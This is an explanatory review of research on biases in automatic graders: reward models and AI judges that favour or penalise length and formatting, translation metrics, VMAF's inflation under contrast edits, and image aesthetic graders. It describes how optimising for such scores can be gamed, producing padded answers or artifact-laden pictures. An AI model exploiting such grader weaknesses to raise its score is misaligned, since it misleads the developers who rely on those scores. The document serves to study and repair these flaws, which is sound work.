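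The meaningful edits all made a claim stronger than its evidence. Some widened its scope, as when "may help some patients" becomes "may help all patients". Others made it more certain, as when "may help" becomes "helps". The judges caught 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the certainty edits. They caught removed hedges least often (21.0%), perhaps because the edited sentence contains no new word to flag.

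An edit counted as meaningful if a majority of the same three human annotators agreed that the edited sentence claimed more, and 246 of 288 edits passed. An earlier version of the study required a language model to confirm that the claim had grown, and the model rejected all 12 of the checked edits that made a claim more certain. A test built that way would have left out the changes that models tend to miss, making the judges look better than they are.

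The invariance figure of .945 covers only changes to formatting, formality and clause order, in 96 pairs, because the annotators couldn't agree on the edits that added words. These judges could still have a strong length bias that this figure doesn't measure.

The sensitivity figure is just as narrow because it comes from sentences that overstate scientific evidence. A judge that misses a deleted "may" might still detect that a recipe has lost its oven temperature. The preprint refers to four domains but doesn't report results for each. Its abstract describes how a request for accuracy affects the two kinds of overstatement, but the main text lists this effect as not yet measured.

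## Do today's text graders reward length?

Some graders reward longer text, some penalize it, and the same grader can do either depending on the task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested reward models, AI judges and translation graders. Their results conflict partly because the graders differ and partly because almost every study measures length bias differently.

### Reward models and people on the same pairs

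In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested graders on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, then used RATE's double rewrite to produce one version of each answer with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human verdict. Paid online raters judged the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many of the questions required specialist knowledge.

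The paper reports two numbers for each feature. *Skew* is how often a grader prefers the version with more of the feature. *Miscalibration* is how often its preference differs from that of the human majority:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\right|$$

Here Δs is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 if most people preferred the version with more of the feature.

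A grader's skew should match people's, which may be far from 50%. But a grader can match people's skew and still disagree with them. If people prefer the longer answer in five pairs out of ten and a grader prefers it in the other five, both have a skew of 50% but disagree on every pair.

On average, the four reward models in the study scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. The models scored the more structured answer higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often as the models did, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in only 12.6% of those pairs. Averaged over all five features, their choices differed from the majority's 39.4% of the time.

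Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each feature with the verdicts. The average correlation was +.36 for a reward model's choices and −.12 for people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's, but the difference in sign matters more, because people tended to choose slightly against the features the models favored.

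The double rewrite can change an answer's content as well as its length. In the paper's sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the long version adds that people should exercise for 30 minutes a day and that exercise lowers cortisol. A reward model could score the long version higher because of that added information. But people saw the same information and usually chose the shorter answer, so 60.1% is evidence of a bias.

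The human verdicts on individual pairs were very noisy. For length, the paper reports 71.9% agreement, counting a 2–1 vote as two-thirds, which implies that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the 89 pairs with a clear majority. Three people choosing at random between two options would all agree 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if they could also choose a tie. This noise can't explain the difference in skew, because random votes would pull people's skew towards 50%, not below it. But it makes miscalibration for length hard to interpret, since even a perfect grader would often disagree with such unstable majorities.

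### Retraining on padded answers

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork preference data, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model trained on such data could easily learn to favour lists. The labels explain the length bias less well, because annotators' choices correlated with length about as much in the training data as in the edited pairs, where most people chose the shorter answer.

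To reduce the bias, the researchers had GPT-4o lengthen the rejected answer in 1,000 training pairs, then trained the reward models further to prefer the original chosen answer over the lengthened one. They did the same for the other features. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
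| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

After retraining, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but there is no clear evidence that they agreed with people more. Switching 15.2% of their verdicts from the longer answer to the shorter one at random would have lowered miscalibration by about 5 points, because people preferred the shorter answer in about two-thirds of pairs, but it fell by only 3.4 points. So the retraining seems to have taught the models to prefer shorter answers in general, not to recognize which long answers people dislike.

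Scores on RewardBench barely changed. This is only weak evidence that the repair did no harm, because the repair favours short answers and the preferred answer in RewardBench is usually the shorter one.

The padded answer loses in every new training pair. A reward model can fit these pairs either by learning to recognise padding or by giving all long answers lower scores.

### Reward models that prefer a wrong answer to a long one

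Several recent reward models seem to give long answers lower scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. They had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, attempt each problem 100 times, then kept one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote the correct answers with more explanation, raising their average to 477 words.

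Each reward model scored the incorrect answer against both correct ones. This comparison avoids the question of how much explanation a good answer needs. People might reasonably prefer the concise solution to the verbose one, but neither should score below a wrong answer because of its length.

The table shows how often each reward model gave the correct answer the higher score, before and after a repair.

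| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

The 2023 DeBERTa model did no better than guessing when the answers were of similar length, but it usually picked the correct answer when it was much longer. The four newer models were less accurate when the correct answer was much longer. AllenAI's model lost 25 points of accuracy, leaving it only slightly better than guessing.

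Llama 3.1 8B may have added mistakes along with the extra 300 words, which would justify some of that loss. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but the newer models also differ from DeBERTa in size and base model, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

The Skywork models that favoured long answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests were trained on an earlier version of the Skywork data and judged answers to everyday questions, while the V2 models in the other study judged maths. Either difference could have changed the direction of the bias.

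Simply correlating scores with length would have hidden the penalty for verbosity. On RewardBench 2, which mixes many kinds of prompt, the newer models' scores had rank correlations of .27 to .47 with length. The mix of prompts could produce a positive correlation even in models that penalise verbosity, so these figures alone don't show that the models favour long answers.

### Removing a direction from the activations

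The repair works inside the reward model. When a reward model reads an answer, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and a final component turns those numbers into a score. Fein and colleagues recorded the activations for verbose and concise versions of correct answers. They subtracted the average for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones and rescaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that points from concise to verbose. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every new answer before the model scored it:

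$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the final component is linear with weights w, as it is in many reward models, the score changes by

$$-(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The first factor is how far the answer lies in the verbose direction, and the second is how much the model rewards that direction. The repair lowers the scores of verbose answers in a model that rewards verbosity and raises them in a model that penalises it, because the second factor is then negative. The researchers therefore didn't need to know which way each model was biased.

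The repair nearly closed the gap for DeBERTa, but accuracy on verbose answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. The model's earlier accuracy on that test had come from a preference for longer answers. In three of the four newer models, the repair recovered most of the lost accuracy. The improvement for Skywork's Llama model, from 67.7% to 69.8%, wasn't statistically significant.

The direction may contain more than length, because the verbose answers also explained more. Removing it could therefore take away credit for a useful explanation. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and Fein and colleagues showed that the loss was smaller than 5 points. That margin is generous, since they report that the top five models on the leaderboard are only about 5 points apart. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points.

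They also tested the repair in best-of-64 selection. On new maths problems, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same problem fell from .076 to .007. The share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, so the repair made little practical difference there. For the open-ended AlpacaEval prompts, they calculated a new direction from similar prompts instead of reusing the one from maths. The correlation fell from .10 to .04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models.

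The method also worked for hedging and partly for the order of answer options, but not for sycophancy. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it made AllenAI's model less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion (36.2% of the time, down from 50.0%). But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it also made the model less likely to follow a correct suggestion (37.2%, down from 82.6%).

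### Translations

Translation offers a cleaner test of length because the source text determines what the output should contain. Quality estimators score a translation without comparing it to a human one. Developers use them to filter training data and choose between candidate translations. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of estimator: metrics trained on human ratings, and language models prompted to list a translation's errors.

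The researchers began with professional translations, which they treated as error-free, between English and ten other languages. They took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and added them one at a time, so the passages grew longer without getting worse. All six graders scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments for every language. On a 100-point scale, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24, a trained metric from Google, and 5.4 to 13.5 for Qwen3 8B, a small language model.

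Longer texts may score lower because the graders' false alarms add up, rather than because the graders penalize length itself. The standard scoring system adds up penalties, with 4 points for a minor error and 20 for a major one. MetricX-24's drop equals a quarter to half of a minor error for each added segment, which could result from sometimes marking an error where there is none. The bias still causes trouble when a developer uses one cut-off to filter passages of different lengths, because the longer ones are more likely to fail.

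The second experiment held the source text fixed. A language model paraphrased each translation, and the researchers selected pairs of paraphrases with similar scores from a metric that does use a human translation. Two professional translators then compared each pair without being told which version was meant to be shorter. The study kept the 1,759 of 1,851 pairs that both translators judged equal in quality. The table shows how often each grader preferred the shorter version, with ties counted as half.

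| Grader | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

The first three are trained metrics and the rest are prompted language models. With 844 pairs in one direction and 915 in the other, differences of up to about 3 points from 50% could easily be chance. MetricX-24 clearly favours shorter translations from English, CometKiwi clearly favours shorter translations into English, and Gemini clearly favours longer ones in both directions. Llama and Qwen were about neutral here, although both had given lower scores to the growing passages.

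These averages may understate the bias because about 60% of the pairs differed in length by fewer than 20 tokens (words or parts of words). When the paper's results for translations into English are pooled, CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 53% of those pairs, 69% of pairs that differed by 20 to 40 tokens, and 75% of pairs with a larger difference. It showed no such trend for translations from English.

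MetricX-24 penalizes passages as they grow longer, which Zhang and colleagues trace to its training data, where few long passages are free of errors. Long translations usually contain more errors, but the metric applied this learned pattern even to texts where it didn't hold. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased between paraphrases.

The proposed fix is to train the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiply by length to recover the total. This reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments, and agreement with human ratings on standard tests stayed within 1.5 points of the original.

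### An audit of 21 AI judges

The largest recent study of AI judges, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), found almost no length bias. It used about 541,000 judgements from 21 language models released between April 2024 and March 2026. Norman et al. define verbosity bias as the correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. On MT-Bench, this correlation ranged from .0004 to .0103. They conclude that the bias has greatly diminished since 2023, when much larger effects were reported.

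But the audit didn't edit the answers, so its correlation can't show whether making an answer longer changes the verdict. If MT-Bench's longer answers tend to be better, a judge whose verdicts track quality but don't correlate with length must be penalising length.

*Judging the Judges* tested five of the same models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict was supposed to be a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

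| Judge | Correlation with length on MT-Bench | Bias score on expanded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | .0011 | +.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .0025 | +.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .0009 | +.24 |
| GPT-4o | .0031 | −.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .0035 | −.12 |

The correlations don't distinguish the judges that favour expanded answers from those that don't. With only 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude could be due to chance, but those for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large for that. These figures contradict one of the paper's summary claims, that all five judges preferred concise answers. Llama and both Gemini models may have valued something in the added text, though all five judges also chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time in 25 pairs where the shorter answer was incomplete.

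The audit's results are also surprisingly close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, chance would typically move a correlation by about .02, yet none of the 21 reached .011. This is less odd given that the judges all saw the same pairs, so their chance errors would be similar. But the near-zero results are still hard to reconcile with Llama's strong preference for expanded answers, unless MT-Bench's longer answers are worse in other ways. Calculating the same correlation for the human votes would show what to expect from a judge that agrees with people.

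Chen and colleagues accept the audit's result without questioning it. On another dataset, a rule that uses only length matches the labels better than the judge does, and they conclude from the two results that the problem is in the labels, not the judge. The labels may well favor length, but the audit is weak evidence that the judges don't favor it too.

Other results agree better with the edited pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that, on average, the three differed most from people's preferences on length and vagueness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with a fixed, harmless string and compared eight judges. Its measure of verbosity bias fell from .547 for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, to about .13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. But a stronger judge isn't always less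 biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the cheaper Flash on the expanded answers.

Formatting may now matter more than length for some judges. In *Judging the Judges*, four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown answers to the same content in plain prose, with bias scores from +.40 to +.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, had a score of +.10. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time on average. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters liked structured answers about as much as the reward models did, so whether this preference counts as a bias depends on the answers and on who rates them.

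A judge's susceptibility to verbosity can also vary by language. *BabelJudge* (2026) measured it at .075 in English and .250 in Hindi for one judge, so developers have reason to repeat an English audit in each language they use. Judges that assess images as well as text are also susceptible. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) gave such judges a wordier answer with the same meaning as the original, and this affected them more than changing the order of the answers.

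## How are image and video scores tested for brightness, contrast, saturation and resolution?

Image edits are easier to control than text edits because a program can multiply every pixel by the same number, without a language model that might make other changes. However, people usually notice image edits. Ten extra words may not change a reader's opinion of an answer, but a much brighter photograph looks better or worse. A tester therefore needs to know how people's ratings change as an edit gets stronger, and whether the score changes with them.

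### Four edits and their side effects

A digital picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. Let v be one of these values, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and v′ the value after the edit. There are two common ways to change brightness, an *offset* and a *gamma curve*:

$$v' = v + b \qquad\qquad v' = v^{\gamma}$$

An offset of b = .2 turns .9 into 1.1, which is out of range, so the program cuts it back to 1. This *clipping* erases any detail in the affected area. A gamma curve never clips, because it leaves 0 and 1 where they are. A γ below 1 brightens everything in between, but it also changes contrast. With γ = .5, small differences between dark pixels near .05 become about 2.2 times as large, while those between bright pixels near .9 shrink by almost half. A grader that responds to the gamma edit may be responding to the extra detail in the shadows, so it's worth trying both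 edits.

For contrast, the program moves each value away from the picture's mean, m:

$$v' = m + c(v - m)$$

A c of 1.5 increases contrast by half without changing the average brightness. Multiplying every pixel value by 1.5 would increase both contrast and brightness.

For saturation, the program calculates a weighted average of the three colours, called *luma*, which approximates brightness. It then scales each colour's distance from luma, its *chroma*:

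$$Y = .299R + .587G + .114B \qquad\qquad R' = Y + s(R - Y)$$

Green and blue get the same treatment as red. An s of 0 makes the picture grey, and an s above 1 makes it more vivid. Luma stays the same unless a value clips. For example, a reddish pixel with red, green and blue values of .9, .3 and .2 has a luma of .47. At s = 1.5 its red value would be 1.12. Clipping that to 1 lowers the luma to .43 and shifts the hue slightly, so a strong saturation edit darkens some of the most colourful parts of a picture.

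To reduce resolution by a factor of k, the program replaces each group of neighbouring pixels with a weighted average:

$$v'(i) = \sum_j w_j\, v(ki + j) \qquad\qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

To test resolution, a tester can shrink a picture and then enlarge it to its original size. The enlarged picture has as many pixels as the original but less detail. Comparing its score with that of the smaller file shows whether a grader responds to detail or to the number of pixels.

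Testers can limit the side effects of editing by recording the share of pixels that clip, meaning their values are cut off at the minimum or maximum, and dropping pictures in which that share exceeds a limit set in advance. They should also save the original and every edited version in the same way, preferably without lossy compression. If only the edited picture goes through a second JPEG save, the difference in score includes the effect of damage from that save. In video, a picture with more contrast usually needs more bits, so at a fixed bitrate the same edit can have a different effect depending on whether it is made before or after compression.

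### Comparing two curves

A score that never responded to brightness would rate an underexposed photograph as highly as a corrected version, so tests should not expect the score to stay the same after most image edits.

How a score should respond to an edit, such as added brightness, depends on what the score is for. A *full-reference* metric compares an output with its original, for example to measure compression damage. If the aim is fidelity, any visible edit should lower the score, even one that viewers like. *No-reference* graders, and the aesthetic and preference graders used to train image generators, have no original to compare with. Their scores should rise and fall with people's ratings.

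Suppose a tester makes seven versions of each of 100 photographs, with saturation multiplied by factors from 0.6 to 1.8. People rate the versions out of 10, in random order, and a grader scores them out of 100. Among the unedited photographs, a difference of 10 points in the grader's score corresponds to a difference of about one point in the human rating. The numbers below are invented.

| Saturation, s | Average human rating | Average score |
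|---|---|---|
| .6 | 5.0 | 52 |
| .8 | 5.6 | 57 |
| 1.0 (unedited) | 6.0 | 60 |
| 1.2 | 6.4 | 64 |
| 1.4 | 6.1 | 67 |
| 1.6 | 5.3 | 69 |
| 1.8 | 4.4 | 70 |

Up to a saturation of 1.2, the score tracks people's ratings almost perfectly. Under a standard that allows no change in the score, its rise from 60 to 64 would count against it, even though people also thought those pictures had improved. Above 1.2, the ratings fall but the score keeps rising. A developer who picked the saturation with the highest score would choose 1.8, but people rate those pictures 1.6 points lower than the unedited photographs.

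The test only works if the edits go past the point where people's ratings peak. The two columns have a correlation of −.08 across all seven rows, but it would have been above .99 if the tester had stopped at 1.2.

The averages can also hide differences between pictures. A washed-out photograph may improve up to 1.6, while a vivid one gets worse with any increase, so the tester should also compare the two peaks for each photograph. An equivalence test is still useful, but it should test whether the gap between the two changes is small, not whether the score stayed the same.

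### VMAF and added contrast

Researchers have tested VMAF (Video Multimethod Assessment Fusion) for contrast more thoroughly than most metrics. Netflix developed this full-reference metric to estimate how viewers would rate compressed films and television programmes. It measures how much information and detail survive in each frame and how much the picture moves, then uses a regression trained on human ratings to combine these measurements into a score from 0 to 100.

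In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues looked for edits that would raise VMAF without much affecting SSIM, an older measure of structural similarity. They took four videos and applied either an unsharp mask, which sharpens edges, or histogram equalisation, which spreads brightness values more evenly over the available range. They used a search algorithm to choose the settings for each video, then compressed the edited videos.

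On a time-lapse video of a bay, histogram equalisation raised VMAF from 68 to 74 while SSIM fell from .88 to .86. Sharpening clearly raised VMAF on two of the other three videos. On the third, which shows a running crowd, sharpening didn't clearly raise VMAF, and equalisation raised it only a little.

The result shows that a competitor could gain six points in a comparison of video encoders without compressing anything better. It doesn't show that VMAF was wrong about quality, because no viewers rated the videos. A lower SSIM score wouldn't establish this either, because SSIM tends to fall with any departure from the original, including an improvement. Viewers might well have preferred the version with more contrast, since the time-lapse had been shot in flat colours that usually need correcting.

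Netflix engineer Zhi Li (2020) explained the cause in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*. One of VMAF's components, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats the output as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. For a single region of the picture, it can be written as

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2 S}{\sigma_V^2 + N}\right)}{\log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{S}{N}\right)}$$

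Here S is the strength of detail in the original, N is the noise assumed in human vision, and σ²_V is the noise added by processing. An exact copy has g = 1 and no added noise, so its VIF is 1. Compression usually pushes g below 1. Multiplying every pixel by 1.5 makes g = 1.5. If S is three times N, VIF then rises to log₂ 7.75 / log₂ 4 = 1.48, which means the edited picture contains more information than the original by this measure. The component that measures detail has a similar rule that raises the score for added contrast.

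Netflix's "no enhancement gain" variant, NEG, caps g at 1 and doesn't let the detail component exceed the original either. Li compared the two versions on one frame of a test video:

| Frame | Default VMAF, without the limit of 100 | NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Histogram equalisation | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed in a mode tuned for VMAF | 104.8 | 87.7 |

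VMAF software normally caps scores at 100, so it would have given both edited frames the same score. A tester plotting a curve has to switch off this cap, or the curve will look flat in the range where the scores are wrong.

The cap reversed the ranking of the two compressed frames but barely changed VMAF's correlation with human ratings on two standard datasets. The videos in those datasets were degraded by compression and, in one dataset, also by scaling. None had added contrast, so the usual validation could not distinguish a metric that gives higher scores for added contrast from one that doesn't.

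Moderate sharpening can improve what viewers see, so Li doesn't regard the default behaviour as simply a mistake. He objects that VMAF overestimates quality when sharpening is excessive. NEG is meant for comparing encoders, where gains from sharpening shouldn't count.

### What viewers thought, and how NEG can be raised

A larger study, *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues, 2021), tuned a range of edits on 618 videos. The most effective edit was a form of histogram equalisation that works on small areas of the picture and limits the increase in contrast. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and a maximum of 218.8%.

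This time 114 people compared the original and five edited versions of six videos, two at a time. They preferred the original in 58.3% of the comparisons that included it, and the paper concludes that the versions were mostly indistinguishable. But if the 1,584 answers were spread evenly over the pairs, about 528 involved the original, and with that many answers 58.3% would be a small but real preference for it.

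The average also combines edits that viewers judged very differently. Viewers ranked one tone-mapping method, which compresses the range of brightness, above the original, so the rise in VMAF was correct for at least that edit. They ranked the combination of gamma correction and sharpening last, yet its average VMAF gain, about 35%, was similar to that of the tone-mapping method. The local equalisation gained about twice as much as either but wasn't the viewers' favourite. VMAF's ranking of the edits therefore didn't match the viewers' ranking. The researchers tuned each edit to maximise VMAF and showed viewers only that setting, so the study can't show at what strength VMAF and viewers begin to disagree.

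NEG was much harder to inflate, but gamma correction with sharpening still raised it by 5.9% on average and 23.6% at most, with gains above 5% in 15 of 22 videos. This is probably because the cap applies only when a frame exceeds the original. Compression removes detail, and sharpening beforehand can make up for some of that loss without reaching the cap.

Optimising directly for the score does more damage. In *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG*, Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) took three neural image compressors and retrained only the decoder, the part that reconstructs the picture, using NEG as the sole measure of quality. One decoder's NEG score rose from 79.8 to 85.1, but its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel error, fell from 31.6 to 13.9 decibels. That is an almost 60-fold increase in squared error, and horizontal lines covered the sample picture.

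NEG also rose for the other two decoders, and checkerboard patterns appeared in their pictures. Retraining the encoder instead caused a loss of only two to three decibels. The damage apparently depended on using NEG alone. When Fingscheidt and colleagues gave NEG 10% of the weight and two conventional error measures the rest, one decoder's NEG score rose from 87.2 to 88.0 and its pixel error didn't get worse.

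Netflix's *VMAF* page lists a new generation of models, v1, released in June 2026. Fora Soft, a video software company that quotes Netflix's announcement, reports that NEG is now on by default. The announcement, *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026), also describes a new component that measures added impairments such as blockiness. The attacks above were all on earlier models, so they don't show how v1 responds to the same edits.

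### Resolution and the resizing routine

The same announcement describes a bias towards higher resolution in the old VMAF. When a video has to fit a low bitrate, the encoder can keep the full resolution and compress heavily, or shrink the picture and compress it less. Bampis and colleagues found that the old model tended to score the higher resolution better even at bitrates so low that viewers could find the compression damage annoying.

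People's preferences for resolution depend on the screen. The standard VMAF model assumes a 1080p display viewed from three times its height, where one degree of vision covers about 60 pixels. On a phone, the same video looks better because its flaws are harder to see. A curve showing how people's preferences change with resolution therefore applies only to the screen size and viewing distance used in the test.

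Many image graders miss losses of resolution because they shrink every picture to a fixed size before scoring it. A common size is 224 × 224 pixels, which leaves one pixel for every 21 in a picture of 1,024 × 1,024. If a tester shrinks that picture to 256 × 256 and enlarges it again, people with a large screen will see the blur, but the grader's input and score will hardly change. A test that checks only for invariance would count this as a pass, even though the grader has lost the information it would need to detect the blur. Some graders also crop the picture to a square, so damage near the edges of a wide photograph may not affect the score.

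How the software shrinks a picture matters too. For example, halving the width of a pattern of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, should give an even grey, which is how the pattern looks from a distance. Averaging each pair of columns does this, but keeping every second column gives solid black or solid white. This error, called *aliasing*, produces jagged edges and false patterns in ordinary photographs. To avoid it, the software has to average over a wider area the more it shrinks the picture.

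Parmar, Zhang and Zhu showed in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2022) that commonly used image-resizing routines introduced aliasing artifacts. They studied Fréchet Inception Distance, a score that compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones using features from a neural network. Resizing the same images with a different routine could change the score considerably. So could JPEG compression, and if the real images had been compressed, compressing the generated ones could even improve their score.

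A tester can run the same unedited pictures through each routine that users are likely to have and compare the scores. If the scores differ from one routine to another by as much as they differ between two competing image generators, comparing the generators means little unless both sets of pictures went through the same routine.

### Training on a cue and then reversing it

All of these tests start with a grader that has already been trained. In *Of Chains and Gains* (preprint, October 2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues instead planted a cue during training to see whether a grader would learn it. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that takes images and text, to predict average human ratings of artificially damaged pictures. They rewarded it when its rating came close enough to the human average.

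The pictures stayed the same throughout. The researchers added a short text to the prompt, in one of two versions, and tried four kinds:

- an arbitrary letter, A or B
- a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source
- a preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50
- a neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once

For each kind, they trained two models. For the first, they paired the "high" version of the text with highly rated pictures and the "low" version with poorly rated ones about 90% of the time. For the second, the control, they shuffled the texts so that the text did not predict the ratings. They then tested both models with the cue aligned as in training, reversed, or removed. The table shows rank correlations with human ratings.

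| Cue | Trained on the cue: aligned | Reversed | Removed | Control: aligned | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | .843 | .799 | .821 | .818 | .819 |
| Source | .881 | −.027 | .781 | .823 | .819 |
| Preliminary rating | .878 | −.011 | .760 | .814 | .817 |
| Repeated sentence | .891 | .594 | .827 | .822 | .825 |

If the test set had contained the same cue as the training set, as happens when both come from one collection, every model trained on a cue would have appeared to judge pictures better. The largest apparent improvement, from .822 to .891, came from the length of an irrelevant text. Reversing the cue made each of these models appear worse.

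Li and colleagues summarise this as an interaction, which is the model's advantage over its control when the cue is aligned minus its advantage when the cue is reversed. If the model had really improved at judging pictures, its advantage would be similar in both cases and the interaction would be near 0. The interaction was .046 for the letter, .300 for the repeated sentence and about .90 for the other two. They also compared ratings of the same picture under the two versions of each text. Repeating the sentence eight times raised the average rating by .59 points, and the letter raised it by .11.

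The model already had some of these weaknesses before training, when the preliminary rating alone moved its verdict by 0.82 points. Training with shuffled cues reduced that shift to less than 0.01, while training with predictive cues increased it to 1.37. Shuffling therefore looks like a good remedy when developers know which cue to shuffle.

The letter result is the least certain, because each condition had only one model and another training run might give a somewhat different figure. A 90% match between cue and quality is also stronger than most accidental patterns in a dataset. Because the cues were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show that image graders learn to reward brightness. Repeating it with brightness would be harder, because reversing the cue would mean editing the pictures, which could change how good they look.

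A tester can approximate the reversal for a finished grader by selecting pictures instead of editing them. If brighter photographs usually get higher ratings in a collection, she can pick out a subset in which darker photographs are rated higher. A grader that relies on brightness should do much worse on that subset, though its pictures may also be harder to judge, as the low-density summaries were.

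## Do the graders used to train image generators favour bright, saturated pictures?

HPSv2, one of these graders, probably favours bright, saturated pictures. Two studies trained image generators on it and reported stronger colours afterwards. However, both judged the colours by eye, and other graders may behave differently. A brief search found no published test that changes only a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation or resolution and measures the effect on these graders' scores.

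### Five graders and the human choices behind them

Developers use these graders to filter training pictures, pick the best of several outputs, and provide rewards during training. Each starts from a neural network that links pictures with text, and then learns from human judgements.

| Grader | Starts from | Human judgements | Uses the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics predictor | CLIP | Ratings of single pictures | No |
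| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 comparisons | Yes |
| PickScore | CLIP | Over 500,000 choices | Yes |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices | Yes |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1 to 1.5 million pairs | Yes |

Most of these figures come from *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) gives the lower figure for HPSv3 and a newer starting network, Qwen2.5-VL.

The LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores a picture from 1 to 10 without using the prompt, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) explains. It therefore can't distinguish a picture that is dark because the user asked for a night scene from one that is dark by mistake.

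LAION, a non-profit that builds open datasets, used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion captioned pictures that scored at least 4.5. About 625,000 of them scored 6.5 or more. Stability AI trained the first versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on pictures selected this way. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings used to train the predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

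They also ran the predictor on 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, and the results suggest that vivid colour isn't enough for a high score. Pop art, much of it brightly coloured, had a median of 5.05, while realist paintings had a median of 5.87. One of the highest medians, 7.09, was for Edouard Cortès, who often painted Paris streets at dusk or in the rain. But these works differ in far more than colour, and the predictor might still give a higher score to a brighter copy of the same painting.

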